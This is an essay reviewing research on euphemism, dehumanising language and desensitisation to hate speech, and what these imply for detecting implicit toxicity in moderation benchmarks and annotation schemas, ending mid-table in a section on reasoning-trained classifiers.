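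People judged actions more favourably when the description used an agreeable term. They still considered both wordings largely truthful and easy to tell apart from lies, and rated speakers who used either as much more moral and trustworthy than liars. Factual details reduced the effect of the wording but did not eliminate it.

Part of the effect may be sensible. A slaughterhouse kills animals, while a meat processing plant may only cut and pack the meat, so someone who objects to the killing has a reason to judge Emily differently. In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of research on how wording affects thought, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) regard such effects in general as a reasonable response to messages that convey different information. If they are right, people rely on the speaker's choice of word when they know little else, which would explain why the word mattered less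 when people were given details.

Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019) describes five experiments on how the label for an interrogation technique affects people's judgement of it. Three took place in the weeks after a US Senate committee published its 2014 report on the CIA's treatment of terrorism suspects, and two followed two years later. Participants responded more negatively to "torture" than to "enhanced interrogation" even when the descriptions were exactly the same, and this was true of both liberals and conservatives.

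Euphemism may change judgement because agreeable words evoke better feelings, or because readers treat a label as a hint about how they ought to see the act. Flusberg and colleagues describe a study of news reports about an alleged sexual assault, some of which presented the accused man as the victim of false allegations. Readers of that version were more supportive of him, but the effect was significant only among those who said that the language about victims had influenced them. Those readers had apparently noticed the label and taken it as guidance.

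These experiments also compare a mild term with a harsh one, so either term could cause the difference in judgement. "Slaughterhouse" may make Emily look worse, just as "meat processing plant" may make her look better. This matters less to a moderator than to a psychologist, because a hostile writer chooses between the same two kinds of wording.

### Bribery and fraud

*Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* (Stanley and Neck, 2025, *Journal of Applied Psychology*) reports studies in which a total of 3,081 participants judged cases of bribery and fraud, acts that hardly anyone defends, as outside observers. Participants considered the wrongdoing less severe when it had a euphemistic label, and were therefore less inclined to punish the person responsible.

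Stanley and Neck also prompted participants to reinterpret the euphemisms in plain terms. This weakened the effect on judgements of both severity and punishment but did not remove it, even though participants knew what the mild terms stood for. In this respect, euphemisms differ from covert dog whistles, if Saul is right that those depend on going unnoticed.

The results fit Bandura's claim that a mild name keeps people from applying their usual standards, but another experiment suggests this is only part of the explanation. *Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool* used six scenarios about corporate social responsibility, some ethical and some unethical. Euphemisms made the unethical practices more acceptable to people and also improved their judgements of the ethical ones. People don't need to disengage their moral standards to approve of an ethical act, so pleasant wording must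 also improve judgements in some more general way.

### How large the effect might be

Research on valence framing, a related kind of wording, gives a rough idea of how large the effect of euphemism might be. In valence framing, people read the same facts in positive or negative terms, for example that 200 of 600 patients will be saved or that 400 will die. Flusberg and colleagues report a meta-analysis, pooling many studies, of valence framing in moral reasoning. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.50, meaning that the two groups' average judgements were half a standard deviation apart. The effect fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results over dull ones.

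If judgements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the favourable version would be more lenient than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 64 percent of the time with a d of 0.50, and 56 percent with a d of 0.22. If wording had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. Another meta-analysis found a d of only 0.11 for metaphors in political discourse. Euphemisms may differ from both, and Flusberg and colleagues warn that the effects of labels vary a great deal with context. Still, one mild word is unlikely to turn many readers from opponents of a proposal into supporters.

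### From descriptions of acts to descriptions of people

These studies mostly measured people's stated opinions after they had read a description once. They do not show whether seeing a euphemism every day for a year would strengthen or weaken its effect, and whether dehumanising ideas come to seem ordinary depends on this long-term effect. It could weaken. Gavidia and colleagues mention the "euphemism treadmill", the psychologist Steven Pinker's term for the way some euphemisms become offensive over time and stop being euphemisms.

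Some evidence goes beyond stated opinions. Besides the 1975 experiment that Bandura cites, Flusberg and colleagues describe one in which people ate less meat if they had read that it came from a "factory farm" rather than a "humane family farm". These labels describe different kinds of farm, so the meat experiment is weak evidence about euphemism.

Walker told Kara-Yakoubian that the 2021 studies were somewhat artificial, because the people and events were fictional and the speaker was unknown. On a real forum, readers often know who is writing and can allow for the writer's bias.

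For hate speech, a more serious gap is that nearly all the experiments are about acts. They are reasonably relevant to "We should help those families return home", which proposes an act, but less relevant to mild wording that makes a group of people seem inferior or dangerous. There has been some work on such wording, including a 2019 study by Rucker and colleagues of labels for people who enter the United States without authorisation.

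Flusberg and colleagues also report an experiment in which the wording was polite and possibly even well meant. Participants read that Christians are just as likely as Muslims to commit terrorist acts, or they read the same sentence with the groups reversed. Those who read the first version rated Muslims as more likely to be terrorists, presumably because it treats Muslims as the standard of comparison. The effect appeared only among people who did not mention the sentence as an important influence on their answers. The result suggests that inoffensive wording can affect how people see a group without their noticing, although the wording here was not a euphemism.

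### Why user reports may be a weak check

Platforms rely partly on users to report posts that software misses. If readers judge a euphemistic post less harshly and see nothing dishonest in it, they may be less likely to report it, though none of these experiments tested reporting. Walker similarly suggests in the University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak* that people may be able to manipulate others with such language "often without correction".

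The finding about lies supports this inference less than it seems, because users can report a post as hateful without thinking it deceptive. Someone who understands that "helping them return home" means expulsion has all the information they need. Stanley and Neck provide better support, since their participants were less inclined to punish an act when it had a mild name. Reporting a post is a small step towards punishing its writer, so users could well show the same reluctance.

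Even so, a modest reluctance to report euphemistic posts would matter mainly where few people see them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 percent of readers would report a blunt version of a post and 1 percent a euphemistic one, each deciding independently. With 50 readers, the chance of at least one report is about 64 percent for the blunt version and 39 percent for the euphemistic one. With 500 readers, it is over 99 percent for both.

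Whether a euphemism is reported may depend more on who reads it than on how many people do. *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) tested politically slanted wording, such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security", on Democrats and Republicans. Participants considered speakers who used their own side's terms more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who described the same events neutrally, and considered speakers who used the other side's terms untrustworthy, immoral and closed-minded. A hostile euphemism might therefore attract plenty of reports on a politically mixed platform, some from people who just dislike the writer's politics, but none on a forum where nearly everyone agrees with the writer.

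Software may not catch what readers fail to report, because mild wording lowers its scores too. Gavidia and colleagues took sentences that contained euphemisms, replaced each euphemism with its literal meaning (for example, "low-income" with "poor"), and ran both versions through a language model trained to recognise offensive tweets. The literal versions scored 30 percent higher for offensiveness on average, a relative increase such as from 0.10 to 0.13. Most of the sentences were about ordinary subjects like death and employment, so few would have come near a moderation threshold. But euphemism could move a hostile post from just above the threshold to below it, and the post would then depend on the same readers to report it.

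## Whether euphemisms make dehumanising ideas seem ordinary

The experiments by Walker and by Stanley and Neck tested the effect of reading a euphemism once. In the GemDetox footnote, Dang and D'Elia make the larger claim that euphemisms and ordinary terms gradually make hatred seem normal. They cite *The Weaponization of Language*, Celine-Marie Pascale's 2019 article in *Current Sociology Review*.

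### Pascale's argument

Vridar's blog post *Weaponization of Language Part 5 Our Virus Infected Speech* (2020) describes Pascale's article as a survey of how disinformation enters everyday speech. Pascale names four tools of right-wing authoritarianism: censorship, propaganda, disinformation and "mundane discourse", or ordinary talk. Ordinary talk is the most relevant to moderation, because the people who spread hostile ideas this way may not mean any harm.

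Pascale writes that in arguments about immigration in the United States, people often use "illegal alien" to dehumanise asylum seekers, and politicians and journalists say "chain migration" when they mean family reunification. Many Americans use the second phrase because they have never heard another. But people learn to see the world through the names they have for things, so the phrase gradually becomes part of how they think. In this way, Pascale argues, weaponised language "normalizes hate and hate groups through purportedly ordinary language".

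"Illegal alien" is harsher than "undocumented immigrant", and "chain migration" is colder than "family reunification", so neither is a euphemism in the usual sense. Pascale does discuss one euphemism, "alt-right", which makes white supremacists sound like a legitimate party. "Remigration", the far right's word for sending immigrants back, is another, and is close in meaning to "We should help those families return home". Vridar quotes Julia Ebner of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, as saying in 2019 that it was shocking how far calls for remigration had entered mainstream politics.

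The evidence in Vridar's outline is mostly historical. Pascale argues that weaponised language has preceded and accompanied every act of collective violence, and cites a report that linked Donald Trump's tweets to hate crimes against Muslims and Latinos. But existing hostility could have produced both the language and the violence. Much of the language was also openly abusive rather than euphemistic, and Pascale calls slurs the essential first step towards justifying violence. None of this evidence comes from studies that followed readers over time to see whether an idea that once shocked them came to seem ordinary.

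Pascale was writing about politics, not benchmarks. As a reason to widen a benchmark's scope, the argument would need four steps:

1. Some ordinary terms carry dehumanising ideas.
2. Exposure to these ideas makes readers more accepting of harm to the people concerned.
3. Repetition makes the ideas seem ordinary.
4. Moderation research should therefore cover such terms.

### Theories of dehumanisation

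Whether an ordinary term can express a dehumanising idea depends partly on what counts as dehumanising. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023) describes two influential theories from social psychology. According to the dual model, people can dehumanise a group by denying that its members have uniquely human traits, such as refinement and rationality. According to infrahumanisation theory, they do so by denying that the group has uniquely human emotions, such as nostalgia and regret. Under either theory, someone could dehumanise a group without calling its members animals.

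*A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) draws on a broader range of theories. The forms of dehumanisation they describe include comparing people to animals or machines, regarding them with disgust, judging them extremely negatively, and denying their agency, meaning their ability to feel, act or think for themselves. In several of these theories, the danger is that people stop applying their usual moral rules to the targeted group.

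Researchers disagree about whether people who use dehumanising language mean it literally. Enock and Over quote the philosopher Smith, who argues that persecutors sincerely believe their victims are less than human. Critics of this view point out that propagandists also call their victims criminals and traitors, which makes sense only if the victims are human. Nazi propaganda compared bad people to poisonous mushrooms, but it also compared good people to good mushrooms. If the critics are right, language could make people more willing to harm a group even while they still believe its members are human.

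### Dehumanising associations in the New York Times

Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky developed ways to measure four components of dehumanisation automatically.

| Component | What the software measures |
|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | Whether the words around a group's name are unpleasant, and whether the verbs imply disapproval of the group |
| Denial of agency | How often the group is the subject of verbs like "search" instead of "wait", and whether related words suggest weakness |
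| Moral disgust | How close the group's name is to words like "disgust" and "sin" |
| Vermin metaphor | How close the group's name is to words like "rats" and "termites" |

"Close" here refers to the words' embeddings, or lists of numbers. The similarity of two lists a and b is

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A newspaper that never called a group vermin could still get a high score if it often used verbs like "scurry" for them.

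The team applied these measures to the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2015, including 93,977 paragraphs that mentioned LGBTQ people. They compared "gay" with "homosexual", which have nearly the same literal meaning. In 2015, the words closest to "gay" included "couples", "marriage" and "equality", while those closest to "homosexual" included "pedophilia", "bestiality" and "adultery". Over the 30 years, the words associated with "gay" became more positive and those associated with "homosexual" became slightly more negative.

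This is good evidence that a word can have dehumanising associations without being a slur, and that a near-synonym may lack them. It is weaker evidence that the newspaper became more hostile when it used "homosexual". By 2013, the *New York Times* had restricted the word to sexual activity, clinical orientation, quotations and paraphrases. Once journalists used "gay" for nearly everything else, the remaining uses of "homosexual" were likely to look worse. There were also few of them, with 208 paragraphs in 2014 compared with 3,669 for "gay".

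The software also misclassified some passages. It classed one sentence as disapproving of gay marriage because of the words "gay marriage harmed them", although the sentence was about campaigners failing to prove such harm. In 1999, LGBTQ terms moved closer to unpleasant words, which the team connects to coverage of the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student. Reports of violence against a group can therefore look like hostility towards it. Mendelsohn and her co-authors suggest that repeated exposure to such reports might still make readers think worse of the group, but they did not test this.

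In *A linguistic analysis of dehumanization toward substance use across three decades*, Giorgi, Habib and colleagues (2023) applied the method to coverage of people who use drugs and had similar problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, where low scores are supposed to indicate dehumanisation, a paragraph arguing that shame and stigma do not help fight addiction scored 0.34, while a paragraph about a heroin dealer who bought presents for his best customers scored 0.72. The method may still detect trends across thousands of paragraphs, and most of the trends that Giorgi and colleagues found held when they used a different word list. But moderators have to judge single posts, for which such scores are unreliable.

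### Metaphors for immigrants

Metaphors are more likely than euphemisms to carry dehumanising ideas in ordinary language. *When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) studies seven metaphors for immigrants: animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities and war. A metaphor can suggest a remedy as well as a threat. Describing immigrants as a flood implies that the country needs a barrier, and when they are described as vermin, extermination starts to seem reasonable. Water metaphors like "waves of immigration" are so common that people can use them without noticing.

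Mendelsohn and Budak gave each tweet a score for each metaphor, in two parts. A language model first picked out the metaphorical expressions, and the researchers calculated

word score = number of expressions / ln(number of words + 1)

so a six-word tweet with one water metaphor scored 1 / ln 7, or about 0.51. They then added a measure of how similar the whole tweet was to example sentences such as "they flood in", in order to catch metaphors that do not depend on a single word.

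Mendelsohn and Budak applied this method to 400,000 US tweets about immigration from 2018 and 2019. Conservatives used all seven metaphors more than liberals, but liberals used them fairly often too. Liberals with stronger views used the animal, vermin and parasite metaphors more than other liberals did. To find out why, Mendelsohn and Budak read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each metaphor. Some writers accepted the metaphor, for example by calling migrants a wave. Others used it to express sympathy, complaining that the authorities "cage them like animals", or quoted conservative politicians to criticise them. Some applied it to their opponents, including one who called Melania Trump a tick.

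A dehumanising metaphor can appear in a post that defends immigrants. Mendelsohn and Budak argue that even these posts reinforce the metaphor as an acceptable way to talk, but they say it is an open question whether repeating a metaphor to condemn it has the same effect as using it sincerely.

People often disagree about whether a metaphor is present. Mendelsohn and Budak had crowd workers label 1,600 tweets, with about eight people judging each one. Agreement was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.67 between two members of the research team in a pilot. The researchers expected this disagreement because understanding a metaphor depends on the reader, so they used the share of annotators who saw a metaphor instead of a yes-or-no label. That measure works for studying trends, but it would be harder to defend as a reason to delete a post.

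### Animal slurs and the acceptance of harm

In an often-cited 1975 experiment on dehumanising language and harm by Bandura and colleagues, participants heard a group of people described either as an "animalistic rotten bunch" or as perceptive and understanding. They were more aggressive towards the group described as animalistic. Enock and Over point out that the praise could have caused the difference by making participants gentler towards the praised group.

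To avoid this problem, Enock and Over used closely matched sentences. In two studies, each with 208 British participants, people read about two invented political parties, the MRP and the NLP, in an unnamed southern European country. They read ten short quotations from voters about each party, most of them unfavourable. For one party, seven of the ten also contained an animal term. One voter believed that "history has shown that we should not vote for" the party, and the animal version added "they are vermin". The researchers varied which party received the animal terms, which set of sentences contained them, and which party came first.

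Participants then rated each party's members on character traits in one study and emotions in the other. After that, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they would support four measures against each party: signing a petition to dissolve it, attending a protest against it, limiting its funding and restricting its use of social media.

| Study | Support for harm with animal terms | Without animal terms | Cohen's d |
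|---|---|---|---|
| Character traits | 58.2 | 47.3 | 0.52 |
| Emotions | 50.6 | 42.0 | 0.41 |

The animal terms increased support for harm by about ten points, but did not lead participants to see the members as less human. Participants were about as likely as before to attribute uniquely human traits and emotions to them. However, the members seemed less likeable. Participants rated them lower on desirable traits, such as being open-minded, and higher on undesirable ones, such as being corrupt, although both of these traits are uniquely human.

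In the study of traits, the drop in participants' ratings of the group's desirable traits accounted for about 55 percent of the variation between participants in how much their support for harm rose, while changes in perceived humanness accounted for practically none. This fits the critics' view that animal slurs work by making people dislike a group. It does not prove that dislike caused the support for harm, since the experiment varied only the wording.

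The design also leaves it unclear whether the animal words mattered. The ordinary sentences contained criticism but no insults, so the difference may come from adding any insult, whether "they are crooks" or "they are rats". Enock and Over call for comparisons with words like "criminals" and "traitors". The results also provide little evidence about violence, because attending a protest against a political party is a mild form of harm, or arguably none at all.

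The larger problem for a benchmark maker is that all these animal terms were open insults. A system limited to explicit toxicity should already detect "they are vermin", even if TextDetox would exclude the sentence because it has no acceptable rewrite. The experiments give a reason to take such language seriously, but they provide no direct evidence about euphemisms.

### Milder wording

Some studies have used language that a word filter would pass. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky describe a 2012 survey by Smith and colleagues that asked some Americans about "gay and lesbian rights" and others about "homosexual rights". People who read "homosexual" were less supportive. The effect was mainly among people with strongly authoritarian attitudes, who are especially sensitive to differences between groups. The survey is closer to Pascale's claim than the animal studies are, because an ordinary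 term reduced support for a group's rights.

Insinuation can also lead readers to dehumanise a group. *Media of Contempt* (Soral, Liu and Bilewicz, 2020) summarises Canadian research by Esses, Medianu and Lawson (2013) on news about refugees and immigrants. When the news suggested that refugees were terrorists or had economic motives, readers implicitly dehumanised them more than after neutral coverage. Suggestions that immigrants might carry disease led readers to dehumanise them and feel contempt for them. Unlike Enock and Over's studies, these found that people came to see the group as less human, perhaps because they measured dehumanisation differently or used real groups about which readers already had opinions.

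Experiments on immigration metaphors have had mixed results. Mendelsohn and Budak report that water metaphors increased support for a border wall in a 2021 study by Jimenez and colleagues, and that animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration in a 2018 study by Utych. But in a 2021 study by Hart, animal and war metaphors reduced support for anti-immigration views and policies. In research by Boeynaems and colleagues, metaphors comparing refugees to criminals pushed right-wing populist voters away from right-wing positions on immigration.

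Hart's explanation is that people notice an inflammatory metaphor and examine the argument behind it more critically. If so, mild wording could be more persuasive than open abuse because it gives readers less reason to be suspicious, which would support the concern in the GemDetox footnote. However, few of these studies compared mild and harsh versions of the same message, and a metaphor's effect also depends on its subject and the reader's politics. McCubbins and Ramirez found that animal and vermin metaphors increased support for privately run immigration detention centres only among participants already prejudiced against Latinos.

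### Whether repetition makes hatred seem normal

Even if one reading had a reliable effect, that would not show that repetition makes an idea seem ordinary. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018). In *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, they argue that people who often encounter hate speech stop reacting to it, and that this makes them more prejudiced against its targets.

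Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance* describes three studies conducted in Poland. In the first, 1,007 adults reported how often they encountered hate speech about Muslims or about gay and lesbian people, then rated the offensiveness of six derogatory statements from 1 to 7. Those who reported encountering hate speech more often found the statements less offensive and were more prejudiced. The third study found a similar pattern in 682 adolescents.

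These surveys cannot show cause and effect, because prejudiced people may already be less offended by hate speech and may visit websites where it is common. The second study was an experiment meant to solve this problem. According to *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a summary for the International Society for Research on Aggression, students who had a session of "desensitization training" were then less sensitive to hate speech than students in a control group, and less willing to accept members of minorities in their close environment.

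The experiment had only 76 participants. If they were split evenly between the two groups, an effect had to be at least about 0.64 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Both of Enock and Over's effects were smaller than that. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate it. No attempt to replicate the experiment seems to have been published, so it would be unwise to rely on this result alone.

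Desensitisation also differs from normalisation. A nurse may stop feeling shocked by injuries without coming to think they are acceptable. In the survey of adolescents, the link between exposure and prejudice was mediated by lower sensitivity to hate speech, not to social norms. Later authors have sometimes blurred this distinction. *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate*, a 2022 review, cites the study as suggesting that exposure to hate speech leads to "a normalization of prejudiced attitudes".

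*Media of Contempt* examines normalisation more directly. Soral, Liu and Bilewicz distinguish descriptive norms (what people commonly do) from injunctive norms (what people approve of). Someone who sees a lot of hate speech might first conclude that it is common and later that it is acceptable. They tested this by surveying Polish adults in two waves, in September 2015 and March 2016. Compared with respondents who relied on traditional media, those who often got their news from social media saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal and were more prejudiced against Islam.

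This survey did not measure change over time in prejudice or norms, which a test of Pascale's claim would require. Participants reported where they got their news in the first wave but answered questions about prejudice and norms only in the second. The heavy users of social media may therefore have been just as prejudiced in September as in March. The survey also measured participants' social media use, not how much hate speech they saw there. Of the 1,060 people in the first wave, 41 percent dropped out before the second, and those who left were younger on average.

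In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain* (2023), a brain-imaging experiment, participants who had read hate speech for about 15 minutes showed less activity in a brain region involved in understanding other people's minds when they considered somebody in pain. The reduction was the same whether the person in pain was Polish or Arab, which looks more like a general numbing of empathy than a new belief about one group. The experiment did not show how long the reduction lasted.

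Other research suggests that exposure to hate speech can make people less tolerant of it. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed 2,622 people in Germany and the United States eight invented social media posts, many of them hateful. Participants who answered questions about free speech after seeing the posts were less tolerant of people with deeply offensive opinions, and less supportive of an uncensored internet, than those who answered beforehand. But the participants were acting as moderators, which may have encouraged them to see the posts as a problem. Munzert and colleagues also report that exposure had a desensitising effect.

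*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies published up to 2021. In experiments, exposure worsened attitudes towards the groups attacked, with an average effect size of d = 0.41, but this estimate was very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 0.005 to 0.82). Two studies found that hateful comments led to more hate in later comments (d = 0.51). Exposure did not increase support for hate content or for political violence.

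Madriaza and colleagues conclude that hate speech normalises prejudice, partly because people exposed to it did not show more outrage or disgust, and so may see it as harmless and pass it on. This interpretation is reasonable, but people might also have been unmoved because they expected such content or because the study showed them only a little. If exposure made hatred seem normal, we would also expect more people to support hate content, but the review did not find this.

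The claim that euphemisms gradually make dehumanising ideas seem ordinary is plausible but largely untested, because the studies above mostly used open hate speech and brief exposure, or did not measure change over time. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, measure how often they saw a phrase like "remigration", and ask them several times what they thought of the policy and how acceptable they believed others found it. A stronger test would randomly assign some people to see the phrase and others to see a blunt equivalent.

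Repeating a term can also make it less acceptable. Most US newspapers used "homosexual" almost exclusively until the late 1980s, yet many gay and lesbian people now consider it outdated and derogatory. According to Gallup polls cited by Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, the share of Americans who thought gay and lesbian relations should be legal rose from 32 percent in 1986 to 73 percent in 2019. Newspapers were dropping the word during this period, so this example cannot isolate the effect of repetition, but familiarity with a term evidently does not always make people accept the ideas attached to it.

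### From a harmful term to a wider benchmark

Even if euphemisms do make dehumanising ideas seem ordinary, moderation systems may not be able to prevent this. The systems would have to distinguish hostile uses of a term from harmless ones, platforms would have to act on the results, and those actions would have to reduce the harm without causing more of it elsewhere.

Current evidence on detection is not very encouraging. In Mendelsohn and Budak's evaluation, the version of the method they used for their main analysis ranked a metaphorical tweet above a non-metaphorical one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They counted a tweet as metaphorical if at least 30 percent of annotators did. Because the method was designed to find metaphors, it also gave high scores to tweets that quoted a metaphor to condemn it. The method used GPT-4o, and newer models could probably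 do better, but no model can fully agree with annotators who disagree with one another.

The exposure experiments did not test removal, so it is even less clear whether removal would help. If a term has already become ordinary, people will also see it in newspapers and hear it from politicians. Suppose someone encounters "chain migration" 20 times a week, four of them on a moderated platform. Removing half of the platform's uses would reduce the total to 18. Removal might do more against a new euphemism that people see mainly on one platform, but software and moderators are least likely to recognise a euphemism when it is new.

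Madriaza and colleagues similarly warn that measures focused only on content may have limited effect. Munzert and colleagues found that people were more willing to support sanctions as attacks became more extreme. Only 2 to 5 percent of participants considered "Women are just different from men" very or extremely hateful, compared with more than 80 percent for a call to kill women. A platform that deleted mild wording because of its possible long-term effects would probably have trouble convincing its users that the deletion was justified.

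These gaps weaken the case for removing euphemisms more than they weaken the case for studying how systems handle them. Pascale's claim would matter less if benchmark makers included implicit toxicity because of its effect on the people it targets. A post that proposes to expel a group of families is hostile to them even if it changes nobody else's mind. Madriaza and colleagues found that exposure to hate was associated with lower life satisfaction, and two experiments reported a large increase in depressive symptoms. This research was not specifically about euphemisms either, but a family that understands what "helping them return home" means has good reason to feel threatened.

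### Contested political and legal terms

Many people regard Pascale's examples as normal vocabulary, which is an obvious objection to covering them. Hot Air's *No, we're not "weaponizing" immigration language* (2018) argues that "illegal alien" comes from the US Constitution and centuries of federal law. The phrase is not in the Constitution, but it appears in federal statutes. A Dartmouth website about immigration reproduces a 2019 tweet in which the conservative commentator Ann Coulter listed several sections of the US Code to show this. Radical Copyeditor's *Re-humanizing Immigrant Communities* (2019), which opposes the term, reports that the US Department of Justice told federal attorneys in 2018 to use "illegal alien" instead of "undocumented immigrant".

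"Chain migration" has a similar history. Since the 1960s, scholars have used it to describe people from one town following each other to a new place. The writer whom Hot Air criticises accepts this, but argues that people have manipulated the term to make immigration sound threatening. Hot Air and the writer may both be right, since a term can be neutral in a demographic study and hostile in a campaign speech.

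A legal term can still be harmful, because laws can contain demeaning language. But because "illegal alien" is used in law, a classifier that treated it as toxic would flag court documents, news reports and the arguments of people who object to the term. Labelling it toxic would also favour one side of a political dispute, since opponents and supporters of immigration often prefer different words for the same people. Annotators would probably disagree about the label for the same reason, as they did with the anti-Black posts that Sap and colleagues studied.

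Researchers can measure terms that may make dehumanising ideas seem ordinary without removing them. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky measured the associations of "homosexual" without suggesting that anyone delete old articles, and Mendelsohn and Budak scored metaphors by degree instead of sorting tweets into acceptable and unacceptable. A benchmark could likewise record how systems respond to "illegal alien" in a statute, a news report and a hostile post, without treating the term itself as evidence of toxicity.

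This reply is correct but incomplete, because benchmark makers do not control how others use their labels. Coral's commenting tool, for example, uses Perspective's scores to hold back comments. Similarly, if a dataset labels every use of "illegal alien" as toxic, a developer can use it to train a filter that the dataset's creators never intended. The risk is smaller if annotators label each use of a term separately, so that a law about illegal aliens and a post claiming that they "infest" a town receive different labels.

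## Ways to bring implicit toxicity into scope

Annotators have to record more than "toxic" or "not toxic" to label each use of "illegal alien" separately. Several research teams have tried richer labels, models that reason in steps, and written policies that mention implied hostility. These all cover more than a list of offensive words, but are slower or less reliable.

### Labels that spell out the inference

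*A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) proposes that annotators record what a message implies and what people think of the implied claim. Schouten and colleagues point out that existing definitions of toxicity variously depend on the author's motive, the message's effect, its wording or its meaning. Jigsaw's definition, for example, depends on effect because it mentions people leaving a discussion. Schouten and colleagues prefer definitions based on meaning because a reader usually has to understand a message before guessing its author's motive or its effect on others, and each extra guess gives annotators something more to disagree about.

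Their schema has two main parts. The first describes the implied claim by whether it is about a situation, a quality or a behaviour, whether it is positive or negative, and whether it concerns one person, a member of a group or the whole group. The second covers attitudes, including whether the author believes, wants or intends the thing described, and whether a typical person or an expert would believe it. Annotators also note whether the implication comes from the choice of words, the literal meaning of the sentence or its use in context.

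The table applies these definitions to two of the earlier test sentences, which Schouten and colleagues did not label themselves.

| | "We should help those families return home." | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended." |
|---|---|---|
| Implied claim | These families leave, willingly or not | Non-white people are kept out |
| Type of claim | Negative situation | Negative situation |
| Time | Future | Future |
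| Subject | A group | A group |
| Author's attitude | Wants it | Wants it |
| Source of the implication | Use in context | Literal meaning |

The two sentences have the same kind of hostile message and differ mainly in the last row. A benchmark with these labels could include both and still report separately how well systems detect hidden and open hostility. The printer complaint would have no hostile claim to record.

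The schema also helps with the immigration sentence, which ElSherief and colleagues used to illustrate threats but which did not fit that category. Under the schema, the author of a threat must intend to carry it out, and someone posting about immigration policy usually has no power over it. Schouten and colleagues classify a similar call to evict Jews from "white countries" as incitement, because its author wants the eviction but probably cannot bring it about.

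Some of the attitudes are harder to defend as criteria. When Schouten and colleagues translate the "white grievance" category from Latent Hatred into their schema, they require that a typical person would not believe the claim. If a prejudice became common enough, posts expressing it would no longer meet this requirement, even though they would be just as hostile to their targets.

A more practical objection is that the schema is too complicated for everyday annotation. Schouten and colleagues accept this and don't recommend that every dataset use it in full. They suggest defining ordinary categories in terms of the schema and checking some annotators' choices with a follow-up question. For example, an annotator who chose "threat" would have to confirm that the text's author intends to harm somebody.

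### Trying the schema on Reddit

Schouten et al. used the full schema for ToxiREX, a dataset of Reddit discussions in English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch. The discussions are about 15 major events from 2020 to 2023, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. GPT-4o labelled about 125,000 comments for training models, and three people per language labelled just under 3,000 for testing. The annotators saw each comment as part of a chain of 4 to 10 comments, so they had some of the context that most benchmarks leave out.

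In one thread, a user asks why Ukrainians in Poland think it acceptable to join a protest in a country that isn't theirs. The question contains no offensive words, but the annotators recorded that it implies Ukrainian refugees behave worse than Polish citizens, and that the user believes this but does not welcome it.

Agreement between annotators was low, especially on the details. The table gives the average Fleiss' kappa across the six languages. After the first two questions, the average covers only comments that the annotators had agreed on at earlier steps.

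| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Could people see the comment as toxic? | 0.42 |
| Is it a reasoned reply offering another view? | 0.19 |
| Is it toxic only because of its wording? | 0.41 |
| What type of claim does it imply? | 0.24 |
| Is the claim positive, negative or neutral? | 0.14 |
| Does it express a stereotype? | 0.03 |

Part of the problem is that a comment can have several implications, and each annotator chose the one that seemed most important. For a comment about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, one annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, another recorded bad behaviour by President Erdoğan, and the third recorded bad behaviour by the government. Each accepted the other two answers as correct.

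To find out how common this was, Schouten et al. reviewed 47 English comments that the annotators agreed had a toxic implication. The annotators had chosen the same type of claim for 38 percent of them. This rose to 72 percent after they corrected mistakes and counted compatible answers as agreement. The higher figure is somewhat generous, because the annotators were judging their own disagreements, and only on comments they already agreed were implicitly toxic. But it still suggests that kappa understates the quality of the labels.

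GPT-4o matched at least one annotator's description on 23 of these 47 comments, though 13 of the matches had small differences. It described something else in 10 and identified no toxic implication in 14. Newer models would probably do better, but GPT-4o also labelled the training data, so a system trained on those labels will learn to miss some of the same implications.

### Models that reason in steps

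Another approach is to make a model work through a comment's possible hidden meanings before judging it. For *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 53,622 comments from a French forum and had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for each one. The model restated the comment, assessed its tone and intent, and named any implicit forms it found, such as irony or a dog whistle. It then gave a toxicity score and a verdict.

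The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate this reasoning. The reasoning is much longer than the one-word verdict, so ordinary training would mostly reward the model for writing good explanations. Delaval and colleagues therefore changed the weights during training. For a text made of tokens (words or parts of words), the quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = −Σ weight × log(probability of the correct token)

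The reasoning and the verdict both started with a weight of 1. After each pass through the data, the team multiplied the verdict's weight by a constant and divided the reasoning's weight by the same constant. With a constant of 5, a verdict token counts 25 times as much as a reasoning token in the second pass and 625 times as much in the third.

The table gives the model's accuracy on 1,388 test comments, half of them toxic, as the team added each technique.

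| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions, no training | 77% | 66% |
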